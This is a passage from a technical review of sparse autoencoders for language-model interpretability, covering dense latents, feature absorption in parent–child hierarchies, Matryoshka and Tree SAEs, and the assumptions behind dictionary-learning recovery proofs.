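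*Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) relates correlations between activations at different positions to hidden properties of the text that persist from one position to the next. Because of this persistence, neighbouring tokens are not independent samples, though persistence doesn't make two features dependent. Two million consecutive tokens therefore contain less information about joint rates than two million unrelated ones.

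### Dense latents and opposed pairs

Some latents fire so often that they also break the sparsity assumption. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents. In layer 25 of Gemma-2-2b, 21 of these dense latents (20% of the layer's total) promote or suppress next tokens that start with a particular letter. That implies about 105 dense latents in that layer, which together contribute more than ten active latents to an average token.

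Sun and colleagues describe dense latents as co-occurring extremely often but do not report joint rates. Firing rates still limit the lift, which is at most 10 for two latents that each fire on 10% of tokens. If two such latents fire independently, their cosine overlap is 0.1.

Many dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions in both the encoder and the decoder. Sun and colleagues gave each latent a score that reaches 1 when it has an exact opposite, and most latents that fire on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The two latents in a pair cover opposite sides of a single line in activation space. If each fires on 30% of tokens and they never fire together, their lift is 0 and their phi coefficient is −0.43.

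This strong negative dependence can arise from a single feature. Latents can't be negative, so a feature whose coefficient can be positive or negative needs two latents, one for each sign. Such a feature would fit the signed coefficients in many recovery proofs, but if it is active on 60% of tokens, it is not sparse.

Co-occurrence counts over documents can differ widely from counts over tokens. In one text, one latent of an opposed pair in layer 12 fired on passages with facts about a casino and the other on passages about the search for a buyer, so the two co-occurred in the document but fired on different tokens.

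Dense latents reflect directions in the activations that are active most of the time, and are not simply an accident of training. When Sun and colleagues removed the directions spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained a new SAE on the rest, it learned almost no dense latents. Removing an equal number of non-dense latents didn't have this effect. However, the individual dense latents may not match the model's features, because, as Sun and colleagues note, a different set of directions in the same space would reconstruct the activations equally well. For example, some latents track the distance from both the last full stop and the last line break, and could be mixtures of two related features.

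### How latents misrepresent dependence among features

A sparsity penalty raises an SAE's loss when latents fire together, so the SAE can lower its loss by replacing two latents that often fire together with latents that don't. This happens to a parent and child in absorption, and to two separate properties when the SAE learns a latent for their combination, such as "red circle" in an example from Clarke and colleagues. Other errors create dependence between latents when only one feature exists. The table gives examples, with made-up rates except in the first row, which uses the running example.

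| Features | Latents | Lift between features | Lift between latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent in 25% of activations, child in 5% | Parent without child; parent and child merged | 4 | 0 |
| "Red" and "circle" in 10% each, together in 3% | "Red" only; "circle" only; "red circle" | 3 | 0 for every pair |
| One feature, positive in 30% and negative in 30% | Two opposed latents | No second feature | 0 |
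| One feature in 5% | Two latents that always fire together | No second feature | 20 |

The first two rows suggest another explanation for the decline in co-occurrence with width. Wider SAEs have more latents available for combinations and more opportunities for absorption, so their latents can become more independent even if the features remain just as dependent. *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, Clarke's summary of the same study, suggests that clusters are specific to small SAEs with coarse latents. That may well be true, but it isn't evidence that the features are independent.

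Comparing SAEs that differ in sparsity gives more direct evidence. In Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues found that clusters were smaller on average in SAEs with fewer active latents. The cluster for expressions of quantity also had more clearly separated categories in an SAE with about 22 active latents per token than in one of the same width with about 80. Both SAEs were trained on the same layer of the same model, so the model's features cannot explain the difference.

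Number words are an example of missing co-occurrence. In layer 0 of Gemma-2-2b, Clarke and colleagues found a cluster of latents that fires on the words "two" to "ten" but not on "one". They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on correctly labelled examples to detect all ten words. The latent that fires most strongly on "one" matched the probe's direction better than the latents in the cluster did, but it rarely fired with them. Clarke and colleagues suspect absorption. The low joint rate comes from how the SAE divides up number words, not from "one" being less of a number word.

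Latents for continuous quantities can fire together more or less often than independence predicts. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, studied properties such as years, temperatures and colours, which Llama 3.1 8B represents along curves or surfaces. If each latent covers a small stretch of a curve, latents for distant stretches do not fire together. If a few latents together span the space that contains the curve, they all fire along the whole curve. In SAEs trained on layer 19, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of these two patterns, with many partly redundant latents per property. Most SAEs had some latents that fired on years with the same last digit and others that carried information about the decade.

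### Checks that could separate the explanations

Bhalla and colleagues used an Ising model, a statistical model from physics, which can remove a correlation between two latents that arises only because both often fire with a third. The model assigns each latent a number for its overall firing rate and each pair a coupling for its direct interaction, after accounting for all other latents. The researchers compared the model with four other measures on nine latents, three each for colours, days and temperatures. The couplings and the conditional probability of joint firing separated the three groups best, while the similarity of decoder directions did not separate them.

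A strong coupling still doesn't reveal its cause. For two latents considered alone, the coupling is a quarter of the logarithm of

P(both)·P(neither) / (P(only the first)·P(only the second)).

The coupling is infinite in a strict hierarchy because one of the probabilities in the denominator is zero. It is also infinite for two latents that always fire together because they represent parts of one property. The method can therefore find groups worth inspecting, but it can't distinguish a real hierarchy from one property split across several latents.

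Researchers can make this distinction using labels that do not come from the SAE. If annotators or a rule determine which tokens have each property, the lift between the labels directly measures dependence in the text. Researchers can then use a probe to test whether the activations represent each property, and compare the results with the latents to see what the SAE has added or hidden. First letters suit this check especially well because a program can identify each token's first letter without error.

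In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated 382,884 training sentences from a grammar, each labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. They raised the correlation between two values, such as "science" and "positive", and trained several kinds of SAE and supervised probes on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2b. The probes identified the concepts much better than the SAEs did. Most methods, including supervised ones, deteriorated once the correlation exceeded 0.5, but one kind of SAE, the sparse shift autoencoder, did not deteriorate until the correlation reached 1.

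If the reported correlation is the phi coefficient, and a quarter of the sentences are about science and a third are positive, a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to a lift of 2.2 and a cosine overlap of 0.64. Phi cannot exceed 0.82 at these rates, so the highest settings, such as 0.9, require different rates, and the lift depends on those rates.

The threshold of 0.5 does not apply to hierarchies, because the phi coefficient between a parent and a rare child is low even when the hierarchy is strict. In the running example, phi is only 0.397, yet an SAE with a latent for each feature still fails to recover them correctly. If the child fired in 0.1% of activations instead of 5%, phi would fall to 0.05, and absorption would still reduce the number of active latents.

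Mueller and colleagues also found that most latents responded to only one concept, but that each concept was spread over many latents. The gains from adding latents to a probe became small only after it had at least ten per concept. Counting how often one "science" latent and one "positive" latent fire together would therefore miss most occurrences of both concepts. Combining each concept's latents into one detector, then comparing the detectors with the labels, would give a better estimate.

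A probe for science can learn to detect positive sentiment instead and still score well if the scientific text it was trained on is usually positive. Training the probe on a sample in which every combination of topic and sentiment is equally common, and then applying it to ordinary text, reduces this problem. No such sample exists for a strict hierarchy, because the child feature never occurs without its parent, but examples of the parent alone can still help to separate the two.

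Accurate detection also does not establish that the model uses two concepts separately. For each concept, Mueller and colleagues amplified the latent with the largest estimated effect on it and measured the effects in the model's final layer. For standard SAEs on Pythia-70M, the ratio of the effect on the intended concept to the summed effects on the others averaged 0.30. This ratio was the same whether the correlation in the training data was 0.1 or 0.9, so correlated training data do not explain the interference.

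## Parent–child features and absorption in language models

First letters provide parent–child pairs whose labels do not depend on any SAE. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues used them to check whether the absorption they had produced in artificial data also occurs in SAEs trained on language models. They found it in every SAE they tested. Later researchers have tried to predict when absorption occurs and to train SAEs that avoid it, but some use "absorption" to mean a different effect.

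### The first-letter test

Each of the 26 letters is a parent, and the many words that start with it are its children. Gemma-2-2b is good at naming a word's first letter, so its activations must contain that information.

The prompts contained a few solved examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word for the model to complete. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues recorded the activation at the new word and trained linear probes to detect its first letter, using 80% of the words for training and 20% for testing. They then ran the test activations through Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. For each letter, they picked the latent whose encoder direction was closest to the probe's. Usually one or two latents were clearly closer than the rest.

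No SAE matched the probes' F1 score. The letter latents had high precision but low recall in SAEs with few active latents per token, and low precision but high recall in SAEs with many. The average F1 peaked at about 25 to 50 active latents in layers 0 to 12 and at about 50 to 100 in later layers. The best number also varied by letter, and rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest SAEs.

Low recall alone does not indicate absorption, because an SAE can also divide a letter between latents in an orderly way. One SAE for layer 0 had a latent for words starting with lowercase "l" and another for those starting with capital "L". This feature splitting does little harm, since a researcher can find both latents and combine them.

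### How the "short" latent carries the letter

One of the layer 3 SAEs has a latent that appears to detect words starting with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fires on most such words but not on "short", which the probe classifies correctly. A different latent, which fires on variants of "short", is active instead.

To find out which latent supplies the letter, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues set one latent at a time to zero and measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. They kept the SAE's reconstruction error in the activation, so that the missing latent was the only change. Removing the "short" latent lowered this difference by more than 6, while every other latent had an effect well below 0.5. When they removed the probe's direction from the "short" latent and repeated the test, the latent no longer had a significant effect.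 The model was therefore relying on the latent's "starts with S" component and not on the rest of its content.

The "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with the probe, about a fifth of the main latent's, whereas the merged latent in the running example has a cosine of 0.71 with the parent. But the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly as the main latent usually does, so it contributes a similar amount of the letter's direction. Its whole contribution to the activation is about eight times as long as its "starts with S" component, and the rest presumably represents other properties of the word.

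A method that requires nearly perpendicular columns might not rule out the absorbed dictionary when the cosine is this low. The incoherence condition of Arora and colleagues allows inner products of up to about 0.16 in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2b, if μ equals the natural logarithm of n and we ignore constants. Most of the absorbing latents that Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues detected have a cosine of 0.05 to 0.15 with the probe. If the probe's direction is close to the true feature, a dictionary containing these latents could satisfy the condition.

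### Measuring the absorption rate

To measure absorption across hundreds of SAEs, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues automated the analysis. For each letter, they

1. select the main latents, adding another one only if it raises the F1 of a small probe on the latents by more than 0.03;
2. collect the words that the full linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent;
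3. estimate how much each active latent affects the model's answer on these words;
4. count a case of absorption if the most influential latent has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.

The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe correctly assigns to the letter. The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples and reported that a wide range of values gives similar results.

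The rate was higher in wider SAEs and in SAEs with fewer active latents, and it showed no obvious pattern across layers 0 to 17. The effect of width agrees with the artificial experiments, although the comparison covers only two widths. Absorption also occurred in SAEs that the researchers trained on two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, whether the SAEs used an L1 penalty or a fixed number of active latents.

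The true rate is probably higher, because the metric requires one dominant latent and so misses cases in which several latents share the letter's direction. It also misses partial absorption, since it counts only words on which the main latents do not activate. The metric does not work after layer 17, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, and changing the activation at the word has little effect. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues describe a variant that would work in every layer and could detect partial absorption. It measures how much of the probe's direction each latent adds to the reconstruction, but it does not show that the model uses that contribution.

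Little is known about the absorption metric's reliability. SAEBench, the standard set of SAE evaluations, includes it, but Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, left it out of his audit because it diagnoses one specific failure and does not measure general quality. To test the other metrics, he trained four similar SAE variants three times each. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished differences between the variants from random differences between training runs. A small difference in absorption rate between two similar SAEs, each trained once, could also be due to chance, though a large difference between SAE types is more convincing.

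### HiPACE and a second meaning of absorption

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for when absorption reduces the loss, but uses the word for nearly the reverse effect. In the "short" example, the child's latent activates in place of the parent's. In *HiPACE*, one parent latent for "fruit" replaces separate latents for "apple", "banana" and "pear", and the SAE no longer distinguishes the three fruits.

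Their model of the data has a parent direction v and K residual directions r₁ to r_K, all of length 1 and perpendicular to one another. Child i has the direction v + α·r_i, where α controls how much siblings differ. Each child is active with probability p, independently of the others. If k children are active, the activation is

x = k·v + α·(sum of the active children's residuals).

The parent never appears without a child, and its strength is the number of active children. If we treat the children's directions as the features, their supports are fully independent, and the hierarchy exists only in the directions. The directions of two siblings then have a cosine of 1/(1 + α²), which is 0.8 for α² = 0.25. If we instead treat v and the residuals as the features, the hierarchy is strict, but with eight children and p = 0.3, the parent is active in 94% of samples. Its lift with each child is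 therefore only 1.06, compared with 4 in the running example.

The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ for every active latent. An SAE with a latent for each child reconstructs x exactly at a cost of λk. An SAE with only a parent latent can fire it at strength k, which leaves a squared error of α²k and costs α²k + λ in total. The parent latent is cheaper if λ(k − 1) is at least α²k, which gives the threshold

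λ_c = α²k/(k − 1).

For α² = 0.25, the threshold is 0.5 with two active children and 0.375 with three, and it approaches 0.25 as k grows. With one active child there is no threshold, because the parent latent adds an error without saving a latent. The first-letter test is such a case, since a token cannot be two different words at once. The formula therefore predicts no absorption in the setting where Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues found it, and the two results are compatible only because they concern different effects.

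The theorem also compares only two ways of representing the data. Zhang and colleagues also consider combining the parent latent with some residual latents, and show that no such combination beats both options. But other representations do better. The table shows the loss for a sample with two active children and α² = 0.25.

| Active latents | Squared error | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Both child latents | 0 | 2λ |
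| Parent latent at strength 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 + λ |
| One child latent at strength 1.8 | 0.45 | 0.45 + λ |
| One latent for the sum of both children | 0 | λ |

When two children are active, a single child latent always gives a lower loss than the parent latent. A latent for the exact combination gives the lowest loss, but a family of eight children would need up to 255 latents to cover every combination. Crossing the threshold therefore does not make the parent latent the best representation overall.

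Zhang and colleagues checked the formula on artificial data with 30 combinations of K and α². They calculated both losses for each sample and recorded the λ at which the parent latent gave the lower loss in half of the samples with at least two active children. The formula, with k set to its most common value, was within 5.3% of this λ for every combination. Because the check uses the same two losses as the theorem, it mainly confirms that one typical k can represent the whole range. SAEs trained on the data are a stronger test because they can learn other dictionaries. In 12 of 16 settings, the switch occurred within one step of the predicted sparsity budget. In the other four, all with 16 children, the SAEs kept a parent latent alongside latents for the residuals.

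### The evidence from WordNet families

To test the idea on a language model, Zhang and colleagues used word families from WordNet, a database that groups nouns into categories and subcategories. They ran the words through Pythia-160m, a small model with publicly available SAEs. In their first test, they measured the share of child words in each family on which the same latent fired most strongly. They had preregistered the prediction that this share would be lower in families with a higher estimated threshold, with a correlation of −0.6 or below. The correlation was +0.41, and they declared the prediction falsified.

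Zhang and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to family size, because one latent is more likely to come first by chance for every word in a small family. They then used the same 50 families to develop a new measure, which compares how closely the SAE's decoder columns match the family's parent direction with how closely they match the child directions. With family size held constant, the gap between the two correlated with the estimated threshold at −0.68 in layer 6 and −0.93 in layer 11. When they applied the method unchanged to new families, the correlations were −0.61 and −0.91. Groups of unrelated words did not reproduce these correlations.

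The new families make it unlikely that the correlations are accidents of the first 50 families. The correlations are weaker evidence for the theory, because the researchers chose the measure after seeing the first one fail and defined the parent direction differently in the two layers. When family size is constant, the estimated threshold depends only on how much the children's activations differ, so the result shows only that families with more similar children have more parent-like decoder columns. Both quantities come from activations of the same words, which could produce part of the correlation. The SAEs also all had the same sparsity setting, so the test never varied the quantity that is supposed to cross the threshold.

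An intervention did not distinguish parents from children either. Adding the parent direction or a child direction to layer 6 raised the model's score for the parent category by the same median amount, 0.0523.

### Matryoshka SAEs

*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) introduced a training method that discourages absorption. It puts the latents in a fixed order and trains several nested groups at once, such as the first 1,000 latents, the first 5,000 and all of them. Each group must reconstruct the activation without using later latents. Early latents therefore tend to learn common, general features, and later ones add detail.

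The running example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the first group contains only the parent latent and the second contains both latents. If the parent latent is inactive whenever the child is present, the first group reconstructs nothing in those samples. The table gives the average squared errors, with both groups weighted equally and no sparsity penalty.

| Dictionary | Error of the first group | Error of both latents | Sum |
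|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |
| True | 0.050 | 0 | 0.050 |
| True, with both columns rotated by 7 degrees | 0.041 | 0.003 | 0.044 |

The absorbed dictionary now has twice the error of the true one, which outweighs its small gain in sparsity. But the true dictionary doesn't minimize the loss either, because the first group is an SAE with too few latents and so benefits from hedging. The loss is lowest when the parent's column tilts about 7 degrees towards the child and the child's column tilts the same amount away from the parent. This is about half the tilt of an SAE with a single latent, and each column still has a cosine of 0.99 with its true feature.

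The protection also depends on where the group boundaries fall. If parent and child first appear in the same group, every reconstruction includes both latents or neither, so the nested losses no longer penalise absorption. A wide SAE with only a few groups must contain many such pairs.

Bussmann and colleagues found that, on an artificial tree of features, a standard SAE absorbed parent features into their children, while a Matryoshka SAE of the same size recovered the true features. In its summary of SAEBench results on Gemma-2-2b, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that Matryoshka SAEs had substantially less absorption than other types. They also scored best or near best at removing targeted concepts and spurious correlations, but Chanin's audit found these two evaluations unreliable. One of them often gave lower scores to SAEs that better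 recovered the features of an artificial dataset.

The main drawback is poorer reconstruction, because the early latents are optimized for several objectives at once. *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems* (2026) describes this drawback as minor, though the reconstruction gap was larger in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial benchmark.

The same method can look better under one meaning of absorption and worse under the other. Zhang and colleagues argue that Matryoshka training lowers their threshold to α², which would make absorption in their sense more common. They note that this does not contradict the lower first-letter absorption rates, which measure how often a parent latent misses its children.

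### Tree SAE

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) builds the hierarchy into the network. Each latent below the top level has an assigned parent and can fire only if that parent fires. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the upper levels must also reconstruct the activation on their own. During training, the method regularly moves latents that have stopped firing to parents that are often active or have large reconstruction errors.

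Cao and colleagues compared several SAE types with about 24,000 latents on layer 5 of GPT-2 Small. On the first-letter test, Tree SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs, and both had less than a standard SAE with a fixed number of active latents. Tree SAEs also reconstructed the activations better than either of the other two. Matching pursuit SAEs had the best reconstruction but the most absorption, which is consistent with their poor recovery of known features in the benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

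The rigid tree leaves more latents permanently inactive than other designs do. In one four-level SAE, reassigning these latents reduced the inactive share in the third level from 8% to almost zero. Cao and colleagues still list inactive latents as a weakness and suggest a softer rule for when child latents may fire.

A strict rule also causes errors if the true hierarchy has exceptions. When a child feature occurs without its parent, a Tree SAE can either leave out the child or wrongly activate the parent. In the soft version of the running example, the SAE would make one of these errors on 5% of the child's occurrences, unless it learned a second latent for the exceptions.

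Neither method comes with a recovery guarantee. Cao and colleagues prove a result about the direction of a parent's decoder column, but only for a simplified case with one parent latent, one child latent and a single true direction. In that case, their loss discourages a parent whose column is unrelated to the child. They do not prove that training finds the features of a language model or that only one dictionary fits the data, and they do not say how many samples training would need. The support for both methods is therefore empirical, and it comes largely from a spelling test that cannot detect every kind of absorption.

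### Whether the model's own hierarchies are strict

The word "short" always starts with S, but the model might sometimes represent the word without representing its first letter. Absorption does not rule this out, because partial absorption also occurred in artificial data in which 5% of the child feature's firings happened without the parent feature.

The Gemma Scope SAEs set any activation below a learned threshold to zero, so a latent that a soft hierarchy has only weakened can appear completely silent. The main latent's silence on "short" therefore does not necessarily indicate a strict hierarchy, even though the parent latent in the artificial soft hierarchy still fired at two thirds of its usual strength.

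The "short" latent's own direction is better evidence. The SAE learned this direction from general text, not from spelling prompts, yet it contains enough of the "starts with S" direction to determine the model's answer. The model must therefore often represent the letter when it processes "short", even in text unrelated to spelling. However, a decoder column reflects an average over many occurrences. If the model failed to represent the letter in one of every twenty, the letter's component in the column would shrink by only about 5%.

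The absorption rate does not measure how common such exceptions are. It counts only words whose first letter the probe detects, so it leaves out words whose first letter the model may not represent at all. The prompts also require the model to give the first letter, which may strengthen a feature that is weaker in ordinary text.

There is even less evidence for hierarchies of meaning. WordNet classifies an apple as a fruit, but "Apple" is also a company. The hierarchy is soft if the model uses one feature for both senses, but could be strict if it uses two. Zhang and colleagues measured the directions of decoder columns, not which features fire together, so their correlations cannot distinguish the two cases.

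SAEs with a built-in hierarchy cannot settle the matter either, because their design already assumes that features are hierarchical. Tree SAE is one example, and *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) describes another, in which a "corgi" latent can fire only if the "dog" latent has fired, on the grounds that an activation cannot encode a corgi without encoding a dog. Even in SAEs without this restriction, one latent may fire whenever another does although the two are unrelated, and dense latents produce many such pairs. Cao and colleagues found a latent in a Matryoshka SAE that shared at least 98% of its firings with an apparent parent but represented a completely different concept.

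A more direct test would train a probe for the letter S on other words, then measure how strongly it activates on many occurrences of "short" in ordinary text. If the hierarchy is strict and the letter always has its usual strength, the values should resemble those of other words starting with S. If the hierarchy is soft, some values should fall in the range of words starting with other letters. If the model always represents the letter but more weakly, all the values should be lower. The test would need to cover many different words, because the direction of "short" itself might overlap with the probe and also shift the values. For now, the evidence supports the view that in spelling the parent usually accompanies its child, but it does not show that there are no exceptions.

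## Recovery algorithms that allow dependent supports

Exceptions to a hierarchy matter because Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's 2018 recovery proof allows almost any dependence among supports, as long as a small share of the samples has random supports. Later proofs relax other assumptions, such as equal firing rates or signed coefficients, but limit co-occurrence more tightly.

### A few random supports among many arbitrary ones

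In the semirandom model of Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan, a fraction β of the samples has random supports. In these samples, each feature fires at a rate of about k/m, and a few other active features can raise this rate by at most a constant factor. An adversary sees these supports and then chooses any supports with at most k active features for the other samples. The adversary does not control the non-zero coefficients, which come independently from a distribution that is symmetric around zero, with magnitudes between 1 and a constant C.

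The adversary can therefore create hierarchies, groups that always fire together, and very unequal firing rates. Even the random samples may contain mutually exclusive features, because the model limits only how much one feature can raise another's firing rate.

The random samples alone would be enough for earlier algorithms, but the algorithm isn't told which samples are random. The adversary's samples are still sparse combinations of the same columns, so in principle they cannot make the dictionary harder to identify, but they can mislead an algorithm that averages over all samples, especially when β is tiny. Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan contrast their model with tensor methods by Kothari and colleagues, which tolerate a small fraction of corrupted samples. That corresponds to β close to 1, although the corruption can also affect the coefficients.

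### How a co-occurring group misleads an average

The method of Arora and colleagues that weights samples by their similarity to two vectors, u and v, can return the sum of a group of features that usually fire together. For example, suppose two perpendicular features always fire together, each with a strength of 1 or −1 at random, and u and v both equal the sum of the two directions. If the two coefficients in a sample y have the same sign, its inner product with both u and v is 2 or −2, so its weight, the product of the two inner products, is 4. If the signs differ, both inner products are 0, and so is the weight. The weighted average of yyᵀ therefore contains only the sum of the two directions.

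The second singular value of this matrix is zero, so the wrong direction passes the method's check for a single dominant singular value. If u and v both equal the difference of the two directions, the method returns that difference. If one is the sum and the other is the difference, every weight is zero. No choice of u and v from these samples gives either feature, and a small share of random samples would barely change the averages.

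### Generating and testing candidate directions

Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan's algorithm generates many candidate directions and discards the wrong ones. To generate each candidate, it picks an odd number of samples, at least 15, as anchors. It weights every sample by the product of its inner products with all the anchors, then averages the weighted samples.

Suppose 15 anchors all contain "muddy footprint" with a coefficient of 1 and have no other feature in common. A sample with a "muddy footprint" coefficient of 1 has an inner product of about 1 with each anchor, so its weight is also about 1. If the coefficient is −1, the weight is about −1, and multiplying the sample by its weight makes the "muddy footprint" component positive. These components add up across samples, while the other features have random signs and cancel. Samples without "muddy footprint" usually have small inner products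 with the anchors. If each is 0.2, the weight is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

The samples in the average can have any supports, so the adversary's samples help too. Only the anchors need to come from the random part, because a second feature shared by all the anchors could mix into the average. The algorithm can't identify good anchors, so it tries every combination of anchors from a subset of the data.

Most combinations give useless directions, which a simple test removes. The test computes the size of the candidate direction's inner product with each of many samples. It accepts the candidate if nearly all values are either close to 0 or between about 1 and C, and a non-negligible share are in the upper range. A true column passes because its inner product with a sample equals its own coefficient plus small contributions from other features.

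A wrong candidate produces values in the gap between 0 and 1. For example, a candidate that has a cosine of 0.7 with some feature produces values of about 0.7 on samples that contain this feature at strength 1 and no other feature that the candidate substantially overlaps with. The proof therefore assumes that a noticeable share of coefficients has a size close to 1.

If the candidate instead overlaps slightly with many features, an inner product near 1 requires many small terms to add up. Flipping the signs of a random third of these terms reduces the sum to about 1/3. The flipped sample is as likely as the original because the signs are random, so values in the gap occur at a rate comparable to values near 1.

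After accepting a candidate, the algorithm refines it by averaging all samples whose inner product with it is at least 1/2. One round finds every feature that fires at least 1/log m times as often as the most common one. To find rarer features, the algorithm uses the recovered columns in a linear program that reweights the samples so that a missing feature becomes the most common.

### The price of the guarantee

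The theorem allows k to grow up to about √n, divided by logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the dictionary's incoherence and shape. β affects the number of samples needed, which grows as a power of 1/β, but not this limit or the accuracy. If all supports are random, Awasthi and Vijayaraghavan prove recovery for k up to about n^(2/3), divided by similar factors. Ignoring these factors, the limit for 2,304 dimensions would be about 174 active features instead of 48.

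At realistic sizes, the extra factors outweigh these limits. One of them is at least (m/n)¹⁶, which exceeds 10¹³ for 16,384 features in 2,304 dimensions. At that size, the theorem does not allow even one active feature unless the hidden constant is extremely small.

The running time is polynomial but equally unrealistic. With six features active at a time and β = 1, the algorithm must choose its anchors from more than 160,000 samples, which form about 10⁶⁶ sets of 15. The column test takes far less computation because it needs only one inner product per sample, and it could check directions from any other method, including the decoder columns of an SAE.

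### The algorithm on a strict hierarchy

In a strict hierarchy, every sample that contains a child feature also contains its parent. If supports were random, with 16,384 features and six active at a time, the parent would appear in only about 0.04% of the samples that contain the child, or a small multiple of that. A strict hierarchy therefore leaves no random part, so β is zero and the theorem does not apply.

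The column test still works on the running example. The table shows the size of each candidate's inner product with the samples, for perpendicular features with strengths of 1 or −1.

| Candidate | Samples with the parent alone | Samples with both | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 1 | 1 | Accept |
| Child | 0 | 1 | Accept |
| Sum of the two, rescaled to length 1 | 0.71 | 0 or 1.41 | Reject |

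The test therefore accepts both true features and rejects the merged direction that an SAE learns in absorption. The theorem about the test assumes that every feature sometimes appears without any given small group of others, which is false for the child because it never appears without the parent. But the proof that the test rejects a candidate overlapping with several features only requires that one of those features sometimes appears without the rest, and the parent sometimes appears without the child.

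The algorithm fails earlier, because it never generates the child as a candidate. Every anchor that contains the child also contains the parent. A direct calculation shows that, for any choice of anchors, the weighted average contains at least as much of the parent as of the child. The test rejects these mixtures, so the algorithm returns only the parent. An exhaustive search over directions would include the child, and the test would accept it, so this algorithm's failure does not show that the child is unrecoverable.

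### Exceptions as anchors

In the soft version of the example, one activation in 400 contains the child without the parent. If all 15 anchors come from these exceptions, their inner product with any sample is the child's coefficient. The parent has a random sign relative to the child, so it cancels out of the average, and the candidate is exactly the child. About 6,000 activations would contain enough of these exceptions.

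The theorem requires much more, because the whole support of a random sample must be random, so nearly all of the sample's active child features appear without their parents. If a sample has four active child features, and each independently appears without its parent 5% of the time, all four do so in only about six in a million samples. The theorem could still apply with a very small β, but it would require an enormous number of samples.

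Exceptions in text are also unlikely to be random. If "penicillin" appears without "medical writing" only in war novels, every exception contains features related to war and fiction. Using these exceptions as anchors would mix those features into the candidate. Exceptions from many unrelated contexts would be more useful, even if none of them had a fully random support.

Reweighting could make it easier to use the exceptions, the samples where the child appears without its parent. Once the algorithm has recovered the parent, it could give zero weight to samples that contain it, so the only remaining samples with the child would be the exceptions. In a strict hierarchy, the child never appears without its parent, so this would remove every sample with the child, and no reweighting could make the child more common than its parent.

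### Which steps need signed coefficients

If coefficients are never negative, the refinement step fails even when it starts from the correct child direction. The step averages the samples that contain the child, and in the strict version of the running example, all of those samples also contain the parent. If both coefficients are 1, the average is the sum of the parent and child directions, which is 45 degrees from the true child. If the signs were random, the parent's contributions would cancel in the average.

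Barak and colleagues proposed subtracting one sample from another to make coefficients symmetric, but this helps only slightly. Among differences in which the child has a coefficient of 1, the parent's average coefficient is still 0.79, so the refined direction would be about 38 degrees from the child. A better correction would subtract the average of samples that contain only the parent. This would leave exactly the child if the parent is equally strong with and without the child, but the proven algorithm does not include this step.

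The candidate step also relies on signs, because the other features must cancel from the weighted average. The column test relies on them too when it rejects candidates that overlap slightly with many features, since the argument flips the signs of those features' coefficients. Accepting a true column depends less on signs, because incoherence alone keeps the contributions of other features small at the small supports that the full theorem allows.

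Non-negative coefficients therefore leave the basic idea of the column test intact but invalidate much of the proof.

### Unequal firing rates

Ruetz and Schnass (2023), in *Convergence of alternating minimisation algorithms for dictionary learning*, relax the assumption that all features fire at similar rates. They study two algorithms related to K-SVD, the Method of Optimal Directions and Online Dictionary Learning. In each round, the versions they analyse select the k current columns with the largest inner products for each sample, fit the coefficients by least squares, and then update the columns.

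The supports come from rejective sampling. Each feature switches on independently with its own probability of at most 1/6, and the procedure keeps only draws with exactly k active features. Features can therefore have very different firing rates, but they remain almost independent. Their coefficients have random signs.

The guarantee is local, so the algorithm must start near the true dictionary. If each round uses a fresh batch of samples, the error then falls by at least a quarter per round until it reaches the target accuracy. The permitted starting distance shrinks only as 1/log m, but even with the largest constants named in the theorem, it is about 0.0006 per column for 16,384 equally common features with six active at a time. A more distant start can also work if each initial column resembles only one true column.

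In the worst case, the number of samples this theorem requires grows with the inverse cube of the rarest feature's firing rate, so if that feature fired a tenth as often, recovery could require a thousand times as many samples.

The proof also requires that features rarely fire together. Ruetz and Schnass approximate each pair's joint firing rate by the product of the separate rates, which is small compared with either rate. In a strict hierarchy, the joint rate of a parent and child equals the child's own rate.

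In the running example, suppose the estimate of the parent is exact, the estimate of the child tilts towards the parent, and the algorithm always identifies the active features correctly. Every sample with the child lies in the plane spanned by the two features. The parent and the tilted column span the same plane, so least squares reconstructs every sample exactly. The update then has no error to correct, and the tilt never shrinks.

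Samples that contain the child without the parent would help here as well. If they make up 5% of the child's samples, each round removes about 5% of a small tilt, and a tenfold reduction takes about 45 rounds. The iterative stage of Arora and colleagues can correct the tilt even in a strict hierarchy. It estimates coefficients from inner products instead of least squares, and its update assumes that the coefficients' signs are random.

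### Non-negative coefficients and sparse autoencoders

Chen and colleagues prove their results for non-negative coefficients, which suits SAEs better. Their conditions are that

- each sample contains at most a constant number of features;
- each feature has a substantial average strength when it is active;
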